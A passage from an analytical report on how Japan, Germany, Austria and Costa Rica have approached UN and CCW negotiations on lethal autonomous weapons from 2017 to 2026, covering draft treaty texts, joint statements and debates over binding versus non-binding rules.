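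Japanese diplomats outlined the draft in their 2024 paper. Article 1 concerns weapons that nobody could ever use lawfully, such as those designed to kill indiscriminately or to target civilians. Articles 2 to 5 contain measures to help users follow the IHL rules of distinction (telling fighters from civilians), proportionality (avoiding excessive civilian harm) and precaution (taking care before an attack). Japan considers the most important measures to be limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, for example through self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanisms. Article 6 is about holding people accountable.

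Article 1 would cover a drone that attacked anyone carrying a mobile phone in a town, but a drone that searched for enemy radars inside a ten-kilometre square for half an hour and then destroyed itself could probably satisfy the other articles.

The sponsors based the draft on existing IHL. Japan sees this as an advantage because governments need not settle how much autonomy is too much. Autonomy comes in degrees and the technology keeps changing, so a ban based on a threshold would be hard to write. Governments can instead ask whether a given weapon can be used lawfully, even before they agree on a definition. Another advantage, which the diplomats did not state, is that a major power that already accepts IHL would lose little by accepting the draft.

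The draft's main weakness is that Article 1 covers weapons that armies already may not lawfully use, so it would restrict a law-abiding army very little. The ban on targeting people that the ICRC wants would go much further, since it would cover weapons that attack enemy soldiers. Japan also insists that an unlawful attack with a lawful weapon does not make the weapon itself unlawful. On that view, a series of terrible mistakes would be a reason to prosecute or retrain the users, but not necessarily to ban the weapon.

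Japan went a little beyond existing law in its own 2024 paper. It said that governments must not permit the development or use of two classes of weapon: those incapable of lawful use, as in Article 1, and lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement, have no appropriate level of human judgment and cannot fit within a responsible chain of command. Japan acknowledged that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement, but argued that it is necessary because only people can answer for violations, and investigators may be unable to find a responsible commander if nobody was involved.

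By this reasoning, the self-launching drones on the island would be unacceptable even if they hit only enemy soldiers. This seems hard to reconcile with the American position that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits.

But Japan weakened the proposal in the same document by declining to ask for a binding text. A political declaration would not forbid these weapons if IHL does not already do so.

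### Effective rules before binding ones

Japan wrote in 2024 that the talks should produce "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules". Its argument is roughly that rules on autonomous weapons will protect few people unless the states able to build the weapons follow them, and that those states will follow only rules they have helped to write and have accepted. In Japan's view, governments should therefore stay in the CCW, decide by consensus and produce what consensus allows, which for now means codes of conduct, guidelines, good practices and political declarations.

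| Date | Pledge on development | Rules Japan asked for |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | No plan to develop "fully autonomous" lethal weapons | An outcome document, because a treaty was too difficult "immediately" |
| May 2024 | No intention to develop lethal weapons "completely without human involvement" | Effective rules, which need not be binding |
| November 2025 | Not repeated | Effective rules under the CCW |
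| September 2026 | Not repeated | Universal and effective rules, agreed by consensus |

Japan's neighbours make the argument stronger. 日本時事新聞, which defends the government's position, points out that North Korea and Russia voted against the October 2026 resolution urging negotiations and that China abstained. If those three stayed out of a protocol, Japan would accept limits while the forces it worries about most would not. Japan raised the same concern in its November 2025 working paper, saying that an "extremely severe security environment" made the balance between security and humanitarian concerns more important.

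Even so, wanting the major powers to take part in the talks is no reason to avoid a treaty. According to the United Nations transcript, South Africa and Switzerland agreed in September 2026 that the talks belonged in the CCW, but South Africa asked for a mandate to negotiate and Switzerland asked for a legally binding instrument. The CCW already has a binding protocol on blinding lasers.

Japan also does not always insist on universal membership. In the November 2025 paper, it mentioned that it was presiding over the meeting of parties to the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China have never joined that treaty. Japan evidently thinks a binding ban is worth having without them, at least for mines. It could argue that mines are an old weapon with a known record, while nobody yet knows how much an army will depend on autonomous weapons, but its diplomats have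 not made this argument in their papers.

Critics of the consensus rule think it lets the most reluctant government overrule everyone else. Reaching Critical Will complained in *Procedural tyranny continues at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2022) that a single delegation had overridden the vast majority, with consensus "wielded as veto". The complaint was not about Japan, but it also applies to Japan because making consensus a condition of any rules protects the American position, whether or not Japan intends it to.

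There is some evidence that Japan intends this. In the January 2025 briefing, its disarmament delegation said that Japan takes part in making the rules in coordination with "its ally and like-minded countries" (同盟国・同志国). That statement, the 2021 conference and the joint papers make it hard to treat Japan's position as independent of Washington's.

Japan's alliance with the United States may not explain its position. India has no such alliance, yet in September 2026 its delegate also wanted further deliberation in the CCW, consensus, and no obstacles to legitimate research. A government with large armed forces, a technology industry and dangerous neighbours might well adopt Japan's position even if it had no ally to protect.

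### Keeping other military AI separate

Japan wants governments to discuss LAWS separately from other military AI. Its diplomats wrote in 2024 that armed forces already use AI lawfully for many purposes, including to help officers make decisions, and that discussion of prohibitions should therefore be limited to LAWS. This view is fairly common, and when the General Assembly asked governments about military AI in December 2024, it told them to concentrate on areas other than LAWS.

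Japan answered that request with a submission in April 2025. It expected AI to improve intelligence, command, training and supply, and perhaps to protect civilians better. It also warned of bias, misuse and a greater risk of conflicts starting or escalating. Japan said that human involvement was essential, and supported the texts of the REAIM summits and an American-led political declaration on military AI. The United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Japan urged the other nuclear powers to do the same.

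The separation matters most for software that finds targets. Detecting and identifying targets is first on the Japanese defence ministry's list of seven priority fields for AI. If an officer must approve the strike, such software belongs with other military AI, for which Japan supports only non-binding texts. If the software can order the strike itself, it becomes part of an autonomous weapon and falls within the Geneva talks, even if it uses the same cameras, model and missile.

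Because an officer would have to press an approval button, the first system would fall outside both Japan's pledge and any prohibition agreed in Geneva, however little time the officer spent on each target. Keeping the subjects apart makes each discussion more manageable, and rules for supply software have little in common with rules for missiles. But it also means that nobody has to decide how quickly an officer can approve strikes before human judgment becomes a formality.

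Japan also attaches different urgency to the two discussions. In the First Committee, it called the expert group the "most appropriate venue" for LAWS and said there was an urgent need to advance the discussion of military AI.

### Japan and the United States in late 2026

Three days after the expert group adopted its set of elements in September 2026, Japan's disarmament ambassador, Ichikawa Tomiko, called the result a "remarkable outcome" (Ichikawa, 2026). She wanted rules that were "both universal and effective", and wanted discussion to continue in the CCW, whose parties include the "major players". She did not repeat the 2024 view that rules need not be binding. She may have been leaving room for a change of position, or avoiding an argument two months before the review conference.

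In 2019, Japan saw the main obstacles to discussing a treaty as disagreements over what "autonomous" and "lethal" meant and what form human control should take. The September elements contained an agreed description of these weapons and several paragraphs on control and human judgment. By Japan's 2019 reasoning, a treaty should now have been easier to discuss, but Ichikawa did not ask for negotiations.

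She also expressed no regret about what had been removed from the elements. In 2024 Japan had called better predictability and reliability a prerequisite for an appropriate level of human judgment, but the September text no longer included the clauses on predictability. Switzerland and Panama joined Austria in complaining publicly about missing parts of the text, and Italy, a NATO member, said it had begun with a higher level of ambition. Japan only praised the result in public, though its diplomats may have objected privately.

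On 8 September Japan spoke immediately after the United States about what the expert group should do next. According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate wanted a mandate of several years with more sessions, smaller groups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how armies apply the law. The Japanese delegate wanted continued "substantive discussions" and rules that could command consensus. Neither asked for a negotiating mandate or a binding text. South Korea, another sponsor of the 2023 draft articles, took nearly the same position as Japan.

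Austria's delegate had already told the meeting that another mandate only for deliberation would solve nothing. Panama's delegate doubted the value of repeating ten years of discussion, and suggested at most five days of meetings if governments chose to repeat it. France, like Japan an American ally, could accept a mandate to negotiate but was willing to look for a compromise. Japan therefore seems to have had more freedom in choosing its position than it used.

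Japan's remarks on the mandate at the November review conference are not publicly known. 日本時事新聞 reported that Japan took part but that the published documents did not confirm any of its remarks. Japan was not among the seven sponsors of the plan to negotiate a protocol within a year. The United States argued for a non-binding text, which Japan had also preferred in 2024. The clearest public difference between the two countries came a few weeks earlier, when the United States voted against the October resolution urging negotiations and Japan did not.

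The final mandate keeps the talks in the CCW, requires consensus and leaves the legal form open. It is consistent with everything Ichikawa asked for in September, but it does not show what Japan did to bring it about, since dozens of governments with different aims accepted the same words. 日本時事新聞 has called on the government to say publicly, before the experts meet in March 2027, whether it still holds its 2024 position and which countries it wants the rules to include.

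### No appeal to Article 9 or the war

Japanese diplomats did not mention Article 9 or the Second World War in any of these papers or statements. They came closest in 2024, when they promised not to research, develop or operate weapons whose use "domestic or international law" does not permit. Domestic law includes the constitution, but they did not discuss what it requires. In April 2025 they wrote about AI and nuclear disarmament without referring to Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

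In most of what Japan's diplomats wrote, the omission of Article 9 proves little, because the article binds only Japan and is a poor argument for rules that other countries should accept. But the pledge concerns Japan's own conduct, so the government could easily have cited Article 9 if it saw the pledge as a consequence of it. In 2019 the diplomats instead cited the rule of law among nations and the need to uphold international humanitarian law, reasons that any government could give.

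Japan's arguments were mostly those one would expect from a country with an arms and technology industry to protect. It asked for a narrow definition in 2019 and warned in 2019, 2024 and 2025 that careless rules could hold back civilian research. It also insisted that technologically advanced states take part, as a government worried about its alliance would, but it never named the United States as the reason and never raised interoperability. Diplomats in Geneva have little to gain from admitting that an ally's wishes matter, so Japan's choice of partners is probably better evidence of the alliance's influence than its stated reasons are.

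## Germany's record in the negotiations

Like Japan, Germany relies on the US nuclear guarantee, but its closest partner in the Geneva negotiations has been France. Since 2018, most German governments have said they want fully autonomous weapons outlawed worldwide. They have been much vaguer about whether that would require a treaty.

### The declaration France and Germany proposed in 2017

In November 2017, at the expert group's first session, France and Germany proposed a political declaration, a public commitment without legal force, as a first step. According to the group chair's summary from April 2018, quoted in *Crunch Time* (2019) by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, governments would have affirmed that people must control the use of force and answer for the results, and would have accepted some transparency. France and Germany also wanted a committee of technical experts within the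 CCW to follow the technology.

Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, reported from the session that most governments wanted more and saw a legally binding instrument as the best option.

*Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, published by the European foreign-policy think tank ECFR, attributes Germany's choice partly to France. France would not support a full ban, and Germany wanted to be a good partner to France, especially after Donald Trump's election in 2016. Germany was also still working out its own policy on AI. It ended up with "a position aimed at pleasing everyone", and campaigners accused it of following France. If this explanation is right, Germany's position was shaped by France rather than by the United States, whose nuclear weapons protect Germany.

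France and Germany took the idea to foreign ministers in September 2019, when ministers from the Alliance for Multilateralism, which the two countries led, endorsed a declaration on autonomous weapons during the opening of the UN General Assembly. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots ban treaty only credible solution* (2019) welcomed it as the first time such a senior group had acknowledged the threat. As the title suggests, the organisation did not think a declaration would be enough.

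### The coalition agreements of 2018, 2021 and 2025

German parties usually govern in coalitions, and before taking office they write down what they have agreed to do. Courts cannot enforce these agreements, but journalists and the opposition quote them back at ministers.

In 2018 the centre-right CDU/CSU and the centre-left SPD rejected "autonomous weapon systems that are beyond the control of humans" and promised "to condemn them worldwide" (translation from Rubner 2020, *Diplomats vs. Robots*). The German verb, *ächten*, can mean either "condemn" or "outlaw", so a government could use it whether it wanted a declaration or a treaty.

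The SPD, the Greens and the liberal FDP kept the ambiguity in 2021. They rejected lethal autonomous weapons that were completely beyond human control, and promised to work actively for their international *Ächtung*. The word "completely" was new, and it narrowed the promise by leaving out weapons that a person controls only slightly.

The 2025 coalition agreement between the CDU/CSU and the SPD appears to contain no such promise. But four months after taking office, that government joined a call for negotiations that went further than anything the 2018 coalition had supported in Geneva, so the agreements are evidently a poor guide to what German diplomats do.

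### Which weapons a ban on "fully autonomous" systems would cover

Rubner observes that almost every government in Geneva condemns autonomous weapons, but each defines them differently. Germany's early definition was especially demanding. In 2018 its diplomats told the expert group that a weapon counted as autonomous only if it could learn and develop self-awareness. No machine could clearly do both, so a ban based on this definition would not have prohibited any weapons. At a Bundestag hearing in 2020, a researcher criticised the defence ministry's similar definition as too narrow.

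In *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Dahlmann and Dickow had advised the German government in 2019 to define human control first, perhaps in a defence ministry strategy. They worked at a Berlin research institute that advises the government and the Bundestag.

In a 2021 paper, France and Germany wrote that before a weapon attacks, a commander should decide the rules for using it, the objective, the type of target, and limits on time and area. The commander should also judge whether the attack would comply with international humanitarian law. In 2022 the two countries and five other European states developed this into a two-tier approach, which would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions.

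Suppose a German brigade is under fire from guns somewhere across a river. Its commander has a dozen armed drones that can recognise objects and strike without human approval. How the European proposal would apply to the drones depends on the order the commander gives.

| What the commander decides | What the software decides | European proposal | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| To search five square kilometres for one hour and hit artillery guns | Which gun to hit, and when | Regulate | Regulate |
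| To search the same area for one hour and hit people carrying rifles | Which person to hit, and when | Regulate | Ban |
| To stop the shelling | Where to search, what to hit and when to finish | Ban | Probably ban as unpredictable |

In every row, the drones are the same and choose their own targets. Under the European proposal, their legality depends on whether a person has set the limits of the mission. The ICRC also considers what the weapon will attack, so it would ban the drones that hunt riflemen. Germany's proposed ban would leave those drones lawful if a commander had limited where and for how long they could operate. The ban therefore has little basis in the dignity clause argument, whose supporters object to a machine choosing a person at all.

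Few officers would launch a dozen drones with no idea where they will go, but a less extreme case is easier to imagine. The enemy jams the radio link, the drones find no guns in their search area, and their software is allowed to widen that area or to add trucks to the target list because trucks might carry shells. An army that loses many drones to jamming will be tempted by that feature. It would let the software change the limits that the commander had set, and under the 2021 criteria nobody would have approved the new ones. It is harder to tell whether the 2022 ban would apply, because its text also includes the word "completely" and the commander did give the original order.

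Germany and Japan hardly differ on what to prohibit. The European ban is very close to the one Japan suggested in 2024 for lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement.

### The Bundestag's dispute over non-binding rules

In early 2020 the Bundestag rejected three motions by the Greens and the Left Party, both then in opposition, for a binding ban on autonomous weapons. The two parties wanted Germany to pursue a ban outside the CCW if necessary, with whichever states were willing. The government preferred soft law, meaning commitments without legal force, and wanted the major military powers to take part. In Geneva it mediated between supporters and opponents of a ban.

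The opposition argued that states do not keep non-binding promises, and that a treaty would gradually bring in the states that had stayed out. They also argued that a government that asked for a declaration at the start was giving up on a treaty before negotiating.

Rubner sets out the case for the government's approach and largely agrees with it. States sign non-binding texts more readily because they can depart from them if circumstances change. Nobody yet knows the military value of the technology, and governments are reluctant to give up something they may need. Non-binding texts could set some ground rules without stopping useful research, and a treaty could follow if a ban proved necessary. Even without a treaty, the rules might become customary law, which binds states because they consistently follow it and regard it as law. The ICRC drew on many non-binding texts when it compiled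 its study of customary humanitarian law. Rubner adds that some non-binding agreements have worked and that states have broken arms control treaties.

The flexibility is also the weak point. A government is most likely to want a banned weapon when it is losing a war, and a promise it may drop when circumstances change does very little to restrain it. A treaty can fail then too, but leaving one takes time and a public decision.

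Rubner's main example of how little a treaty achieves without the major powers is the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which grew out of failed talks in the CCW. By 2020, 110 states had joined, but the leading makers and users had not. Germany's experience suggests that such a treaty can achieve more than Rubner allows. Germany joined without the United States and destroyed the Bundeswehr's large stock of cluster munitions. The treaty did not reduce the American arsenal, but it led a medium-sized military power with an arms industry to give up these weapons, and several such powers are now developing autonomous weapons.

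*Laws for LAWS*, a later paper from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the SPD, leans towards the opposition's view. It recommends legal standards among willing states, which could then influence the rest, and negotiations through the General Assembly or a separate process. It also recommends that governments examine a ban on weapons that target people. The SPD-led federal government of the time did not take this advice.

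The Greens' time in office is a better test of how much the dispute mattered. Annalena Baerbock, a Green, was foreign minister from December 2021 to May 2025. Under her, German diplomats signed the 2022 European paper and kept negotiating within the CCW. Either the party had changed its mind, or the foreign ministry's reasons, its coalition partners or the war in Ukraine left it little room for the policy it had demanded in opposition. Germany's position changed most clearly in its content, from asking for a declaration of principles to asking for a prohibition.

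### A prohibition without a demand for a treaty

In November 2024, Germany told the CCW's parties that it would keep working within the convention for an "effective prohibition of fully autonomous weapons systems" (Germany 2024). It also wanted regulations for weapons with autonomous functions, and said that armies should develop and use weapons only "within a framework of human control". Germany did not ask for a protocol or anything legally binding in the ten-paragraph statement.

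This looks like a contradiction, because a declaration can discourage a weapon but not prohibit it. Prohibition requires law, and every prohibition in the CCW so far is in a binding protocol. The most natural reading of the German sentence is therefore that Germany wanted another protocol, though its diplomats did not say so explicitly.

Germany's negotiators had a tactical reason not to push for a treaty. They were looking for a "landing zone that can be acceptable in consensus", and Russia and the United States would not have accepted a treaty. Agreeing first on which weapons were unacceptable would leave governments less to argue about when they later discussed the legal form. For the same reason, Germany did not insist on particular wording. It saw broad agreement that people must remain involved in decisions to use force, "whatever language countries choose". Japan had been much more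 particular about the choice between "control" and "judgment".

Germany also wanted the states that will build these weapons to take part in the negotiations. France (2024) argued more fully at the same meeting that the CCW is the only forum where governments can propose measures that everyone accepts, and that the likely developers will therefore carry out. This is nearly the same as Japan's case for "effective rules". The European Union (2024), to which Germany and France belong, also supported the two-tier approach and hoped the expert group would finish before the end of 2025.

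Germany wanted discussion of autonomous weapons to stay in the CCW in Geneva rather than move to New York. It congratulated Austria on a General Assembly resolution about these weapons and thanked Austria for including a line on the central role of the Geneva group. Germany hoped that a meeting planned in New York for 2025 would "complement" the group's work.

Germany's tactic of seeking agreement on content before legal form has not worked very well. In September 2026 governments agreed on the content and left the legal form open, but Russia and the United States got safeguards removed from the text on the last day. Two months later the legal form was as contested as ever. Germany's restraint on the legal question does not seem to have led to stronger rules, though openly demanding a treaty might have led to no agreed text at all.

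The 2024 paper does not mention the Basic Law, human dignity, the Second World War, NATO or interoperability. Like Japan's papers, it could have come from almost any European government.

### The statement by 42 states

On 5 September 2025 a Brazilian delegate spoke for 39 parties to the CCW and three observer states, including Germany, France, Austria and Costa Rica but not Japan, Britain or the United States. In Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), the 42 states called the rolling text "a sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument". They were ready to start those negotiations within the CCW, and thought any differences left at the end of the group's mandate could be settled there.

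This was a real step for Germany, which in November 2024 had asked the other parties to "continue the discussion" and ten months later asked them to negotiate. But the 42 states did not say that the instrument should be binding. They praised the text for following the example of the CCW's existing protocols, which are treaties, and endorsed its two tiers of prohibitions and restrictions. Austria, which wanted a treaty, could accept this as a sufficient hint of one, and France, which had resisted a treaty for years, could accept it because it left the question open.

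*UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the British campaign group Article 36, criticises Britain for not joining the 42 states' statement. The group pointed out that Britain had helped lead a statement in May 2025 calling the CCW the best chance of progress, but stayed silent when others proposed to make progress. It described joining the 42 states' statement as "a very low level of ask". The criticism of Britain is fair, but it also means Germany gave up little by signing. The text had no ban on weapons that target people, and Article 36 thought it quite likely that Russia or the United States would block negotiations anyway.

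Sixteen of the 42 states belonged to NATO, so membership did not prevent a state from signing. But the list in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows NATO members in two camps. Germany submitted a paper with France, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and others. The United States, Britain, Poland and the other sponsors of the 2023 draft articles resubmitted them, joined by Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

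Fear of Russia may explain only part of why the Baltic states and Poland stayed close to Washington, since Finland and Norway also border Russia and both signed the Brazilian statement. Germany could choose its partners and has worked with a wide range of states. The year before, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, it had written one paper with six European states and another, on bias in autonomous weapons, with Canada, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico and Panama.

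By 4 September 2026 more than 70 states supported using the group's text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reported that a record number favoured negotiating "legally binding rules". The statement Germany had joined was less specific, although many of the 70 surely wanted binding rules.

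### Germany's position in November 2026

Accounts of what Germany wanted at the review conference conflict. In one, Germany, France and Britain together backed negotiations and left the legal status of the result open. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relays a Guardian report that all three, along with Japan, South Korea and Turkey, resisted being bound by a new law and advocated a non-binding agreement instead. Diplomats did the decisive drafting behind closed doors, so what the Germans said there is known only second-hand.

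Germany's written statements fit the first account better. It promised in 2024 to work for a prohibition and declared itself ready to negotiate in 2025. If it then argued for a non-binding text, it reversed itself within fourteen months, and nobody has reported a reason. The Guardian's list also combines countries with different records, since only Germany and France, of those listed, had signed the Brazilian statement. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the same article reports that European and NATO states said they supported or were open to a new protocol.

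The accounts may describe the same behaviour. A government that offers to negotiate "an instrument" but won't say whether it should be a treaty is backing negotiations while declining, at least for now, to be bound. A diplomat hoping to keep the Americans in the talks would stress the offer, while a campaigner who had waited twelve years for a treaty would notice the refusal.

A joint line of this kind would have been a bigger change for Britain than for Germany. According to the United Nations transcript, the British delegate had asked in September for a new mandate that could "command broad support" and preserve the consensus, but had not mentioned negotiations or a treaty. France had already said it could accept a mandate to negotiate.

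Germany did not sponsor the strongest proposal, a plan to negotiate a protocol within a year. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) lists the seven sponsors as Austria and six others, including Germany's NATO ally Belgium. Most likely, Germany wanted negotiations and would have accepted a protocol but would not make one a condition. The evidence that it would have accepted a protocol is the weakest, because it rests on the 2024 promise of a prohibition rather than on any known German statement from November.

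Even on the less flattering account, Germany's position differed noticeably from the American one. The United States wanted five years for a non-binding text, whereas Germany had since at least 2022 wanted to prohibit one class of weapons. In 2024 Germany had also cited the "enormous speed of technological developments", and its European partners had hoped to finish the elements by 2025. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty in fifteen months.

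Germany and the United States were both willing to accept a result without legal force. The United States wanted that result, while Germany apparently accepted it for the sake of consensus. This difference matters less than it should in a body where one objection can block a decision. Løvold reports that at one point on the last night, the draft mandate provided for an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol". That wording would have fit Germany's record almost exactly, but the next version omitted the presumption.

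Under the surviving mandate, the expert group must recommend a legal form in 2028. Germany, which is now buying attack drones, will then have to say whether the prohibition it promised in 2024 should be legally binding.

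## The records of Austria and Costa Rica in the negotiations

Austria and Costa Rica have been much clearer than Germany about the legal form they want. Both governments ask for a binding treaty in their own statements, and did so before most others. But they have put very different amounts of work into getting one. Austria has spent eight years writing proposals, hosting meetings and collecting sponsors, while Costa Rica did its most important work in 2023 and has since mostly made speeches in New York.

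### How Austria came to lead

In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the expert group negotiate a legally binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over autonomous weapons' "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. France and Germany were still promoting their political declaration. The proposal needed consensus and didn't get it, so the group continued its discussions.

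Austria then took the issue of autonomous weapons to the First Committee in New York, where no state has a veto. In October 2022 it read out a joint statement for 70 states, including many NATO members. The wording was mild. The statement referred to human control, judgement and involvement together, so the signatories did not have to choose between the rival terms, and it said that measures might include good practices as well as limits. The statement was not binding, but it showed that governments would discuss these weapons outside Geneva.

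A year later Austria introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, with 43 co-sponsors, according to Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). The resolution also gave the subject its own item on the Assembly's agenda. This may have been its most important provision, because it allowed supporters to return each autumn with a slightly stronger text.

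| Year | Main request in the resolution |
|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | Completion of the Geneva elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | That the CCW's parties "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

None of these requests was for a treaty. Austria and 20 other states drafted the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Its only reference to a legally binding instrument is a line "noting" that the Secretary-General had called for one, which in UN usage neither supports nor rejects the call. The draft refers to "the role of humans in the use of force" rather than meaningful human control, the standard Austria prefers. It also acknowledges that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances. The draft contains no red lines,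 although Austria called a legal framework "with clear red lines" a priority when it introduced the text.

Austria evidently gave up some of the resolution's substance to win more votes. Undecided governments could support a text like this, and a large majority helps rebut the claim that only campaigners want rules. The drawback is that a government could vote for the resolution in New York and still argue for guidelines in Geneva, and no one could show that it was being inconsistent.

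The 2025 text kept one Austrian idea by affirming that human rights law and international criminal law, as well as IHL, apply to autonomous weapons. In its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, Austria had argued that people would very probably use such weapons outside armed conflict, that much of the technology also has civilian uses, and that private companies do most of the design. If border police used an armed drone in peacetime to pick out people crossing a river at night, IHL would not apply, but human rights law would, which is stricter because police may generally kill only to protect life. The CCW talks in Geneva deal with weapons of war, so they are poorly suited to discussing police use. If Austria is right about where these weapons will be used, the General Assembly can address uses that the CCW cannot.

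### The Vienna conference and the New York consultations

In April 2024, Austria hosted a conference in Vienna titled *Humanity at the Crossroads*, which drew delegates from more than 140 countries. The conference produced a chair's summary, which the host writes on its own responsibility and no delegation can block. Each government decides afterwards whether to endorse it.

The Austrian chair could therefore speak more frankly than the Austrian drafters in New York. The summary calls the targeting of people "a most pressing ethical issue" and contains a commitment to work urgently for "an international legal instrument". It also lists the risks of biased data, a lower political threshold for using force, and escalation between machines. For example, two navies might patrol a disputed sea boundary with armed drones programmed to return fire. If one drone mistook a flare for a missile and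 fired, the fleets could be fighting before any officer on either side knew why.

By August 2024, 32 states had endorsed the summary, less than a quarter of the number that attended. Far more governments had supported the milder resolution a few months earlier, but Austria could not win a large majority for a text close to its own views.

Austrian diplomats often call the present an "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who directed the building of the first atomic bombs. The comparison conveys urgency, but governments did not agree on limits before the United States used the bombs in 1945, which is a reason to expect the negotiations on military AI to fail too.

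The 2024 resolution led to two days of consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. The programme, in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), included separate sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions. The more than sixty UN members outside the CCW could take part as equals. Governments that prefer the CCW had worried about a rival process, and Australia had told the Secretary-General in 2024 that it did not support a parallel one. Austria (2025) tried to reassure them by calling the consultations "an important bridge" to the work in Geneva and suggesting that non-members join the CCW or attend it as observers.

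The Austrian foreign ministry also took the debate to conferences on internet governance in Riyadh, Strasbourg and Oslo, which disarmament diplomats do not usually attend. In Strasbourg, Ambassador Aloisia Wörgetter said that Austria had tried and failed to include defence in the Council of Europe's convention on AI (Digital Watch, *Pre 10*, 2025). She also supported the REAIM summits and the American-led declaration on military AI. Austria thus accepts non-binding texts for military AI in general and wants a treaty only for weapons. Japan also separates the two subjects but does not ask for a treaty on either.

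### The seven-state proposal of October 2026

In October 2026 Austria made nearly the same request to the CCW as it had in 2018. Brazil and Chile had joined it in 2018. This time Brazil joined it again, along with Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. All of them except Panama had been among the first sponsors of the 2025 resolution. Belgium was the only NATO member in either group.

The seven proposed an expert group, open to all parties, that would meet in Geneva for three sessions totalling 25 days in 2027. It would then submit a draft protocol to the CCW's annual meeting later that year. The old expert group had met for 30 days over three years, so the new one would have met for two and a half times as many days a year.

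As Løvold points out, the proposal did not list any prohibitions or restrictions. Negotiators would build on the September elements. This was a concession by Austria, whose delegate had just complained about the last-minute changes to those elements. But any state could have proposed restoring the deleted safeguards during negotiations, and the seven benefited from starting with a text that Russia and the United States had accepted.

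Richard Lennane, an adviser at the ICRC, was encouraged that states were drafting mandates to negotiate a binding instrument "and to do so quickly". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots urged other governments to join. But a short deadline would not have removed Russia's veto, and Russia could have blocked a finished draft in late 2027 as easily as it blocked the agenda in 2026. If the CCW could not produce a protocol, the short timetable would have let supporters of a protocol find out a year sooner and seek one elsewhere.

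About a dozen states backed the one-year deadline at the review conference. Most preferred the Peruvian chair's two-year plan, and the seven states' timetable never became the basis for discussion. By Friday afternoon delegates were considering a "framework protocol", a term that apparently nobody in the room could explain, since the CCW is already a framework. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations "of any kind", and if that is true, no redrafting that week could have saved either plan.

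The final mandate provides for twenty days of meetings before the report is due, fewer than the seven had wanted for 2027 alone. Austria also had a veto, but it let the weaker mandate pass even though its delegate had said in September that more deliberation would solve nothing. The alternative was probably no expert group.

Some campaigners think supporters should now leave the CCW. The day before the conference opened, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that the head of the Norwegian Red Cross wanted Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process". Governments made the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions that way. Austria has done much of the preparation, with an agenda item in New York, a record of governments' views and a reliable majority. But that majority voted for texts that direct the work to the CCW,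 and some of those governments would not follow Austria out of it.

### The Belén conference and draft Protocol VI

Costa Rica organised the first regional conference on autonomous weapons in Belén, near San José, in February 2023. Latin American and Caribbean officials met experts, campaigners and international organisations there for two days. More than thirty states endorsed the closing communiqué, promising to promote "the urgent negotiation of a legally binding international instrument" with prohibitions and regulations (The Tico Times' *Latin America Warns of the Urgent Need for Autonomous Weapons Legislation* (2023)).

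In the communiqué, governments promise to promote talks, but they do not commit to ratifying the result, giving up any weapon, or spending a particular amount of effort. A state that endorsed it and then did nothing would be disappointing but hardly in breach. Even so, it was unusual for almost a whole region to take a position on legal form that most of Europe was avoiding.

Governments from further away also attended. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Costa Rica Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact* contains a speech that refers to shared values, including "the inviolability of the dignity of man". Caribbean governments adopted their own declaration that September. They supported a treaty and raised regional concerns, such as criminals and terrorists obtaining the weapons, and the effects on policing and borders.

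In May 2023 Costa Rica and thirteen other sponsors, most of them Latin American, gave the expert group a draft Protocol VI to the CCW. It would have required meaningful human control over the selection and attack of targets, prohibited weapons that nobody can control in this way, and regulated the rest.

The group therefore had two complete texts to consider that spring, since Japan, the United States and their partners had just submitted their draft articles. Both texts would limit how users employ the weapons. Draft Protocol VI would also rule out a drone whose operators have no real say in what it hits, even if its attacks are accurate and proportionate. The test in the draft articles is only whether such a drone can comply with IHL. The group adopted neither text, and from 2024 it worked on the chair's rolling text. Austria did not sponsor draft Protocol VI, and of the seven states of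 October 2026, only Panama did.

### Costa Rica's statements since 2024

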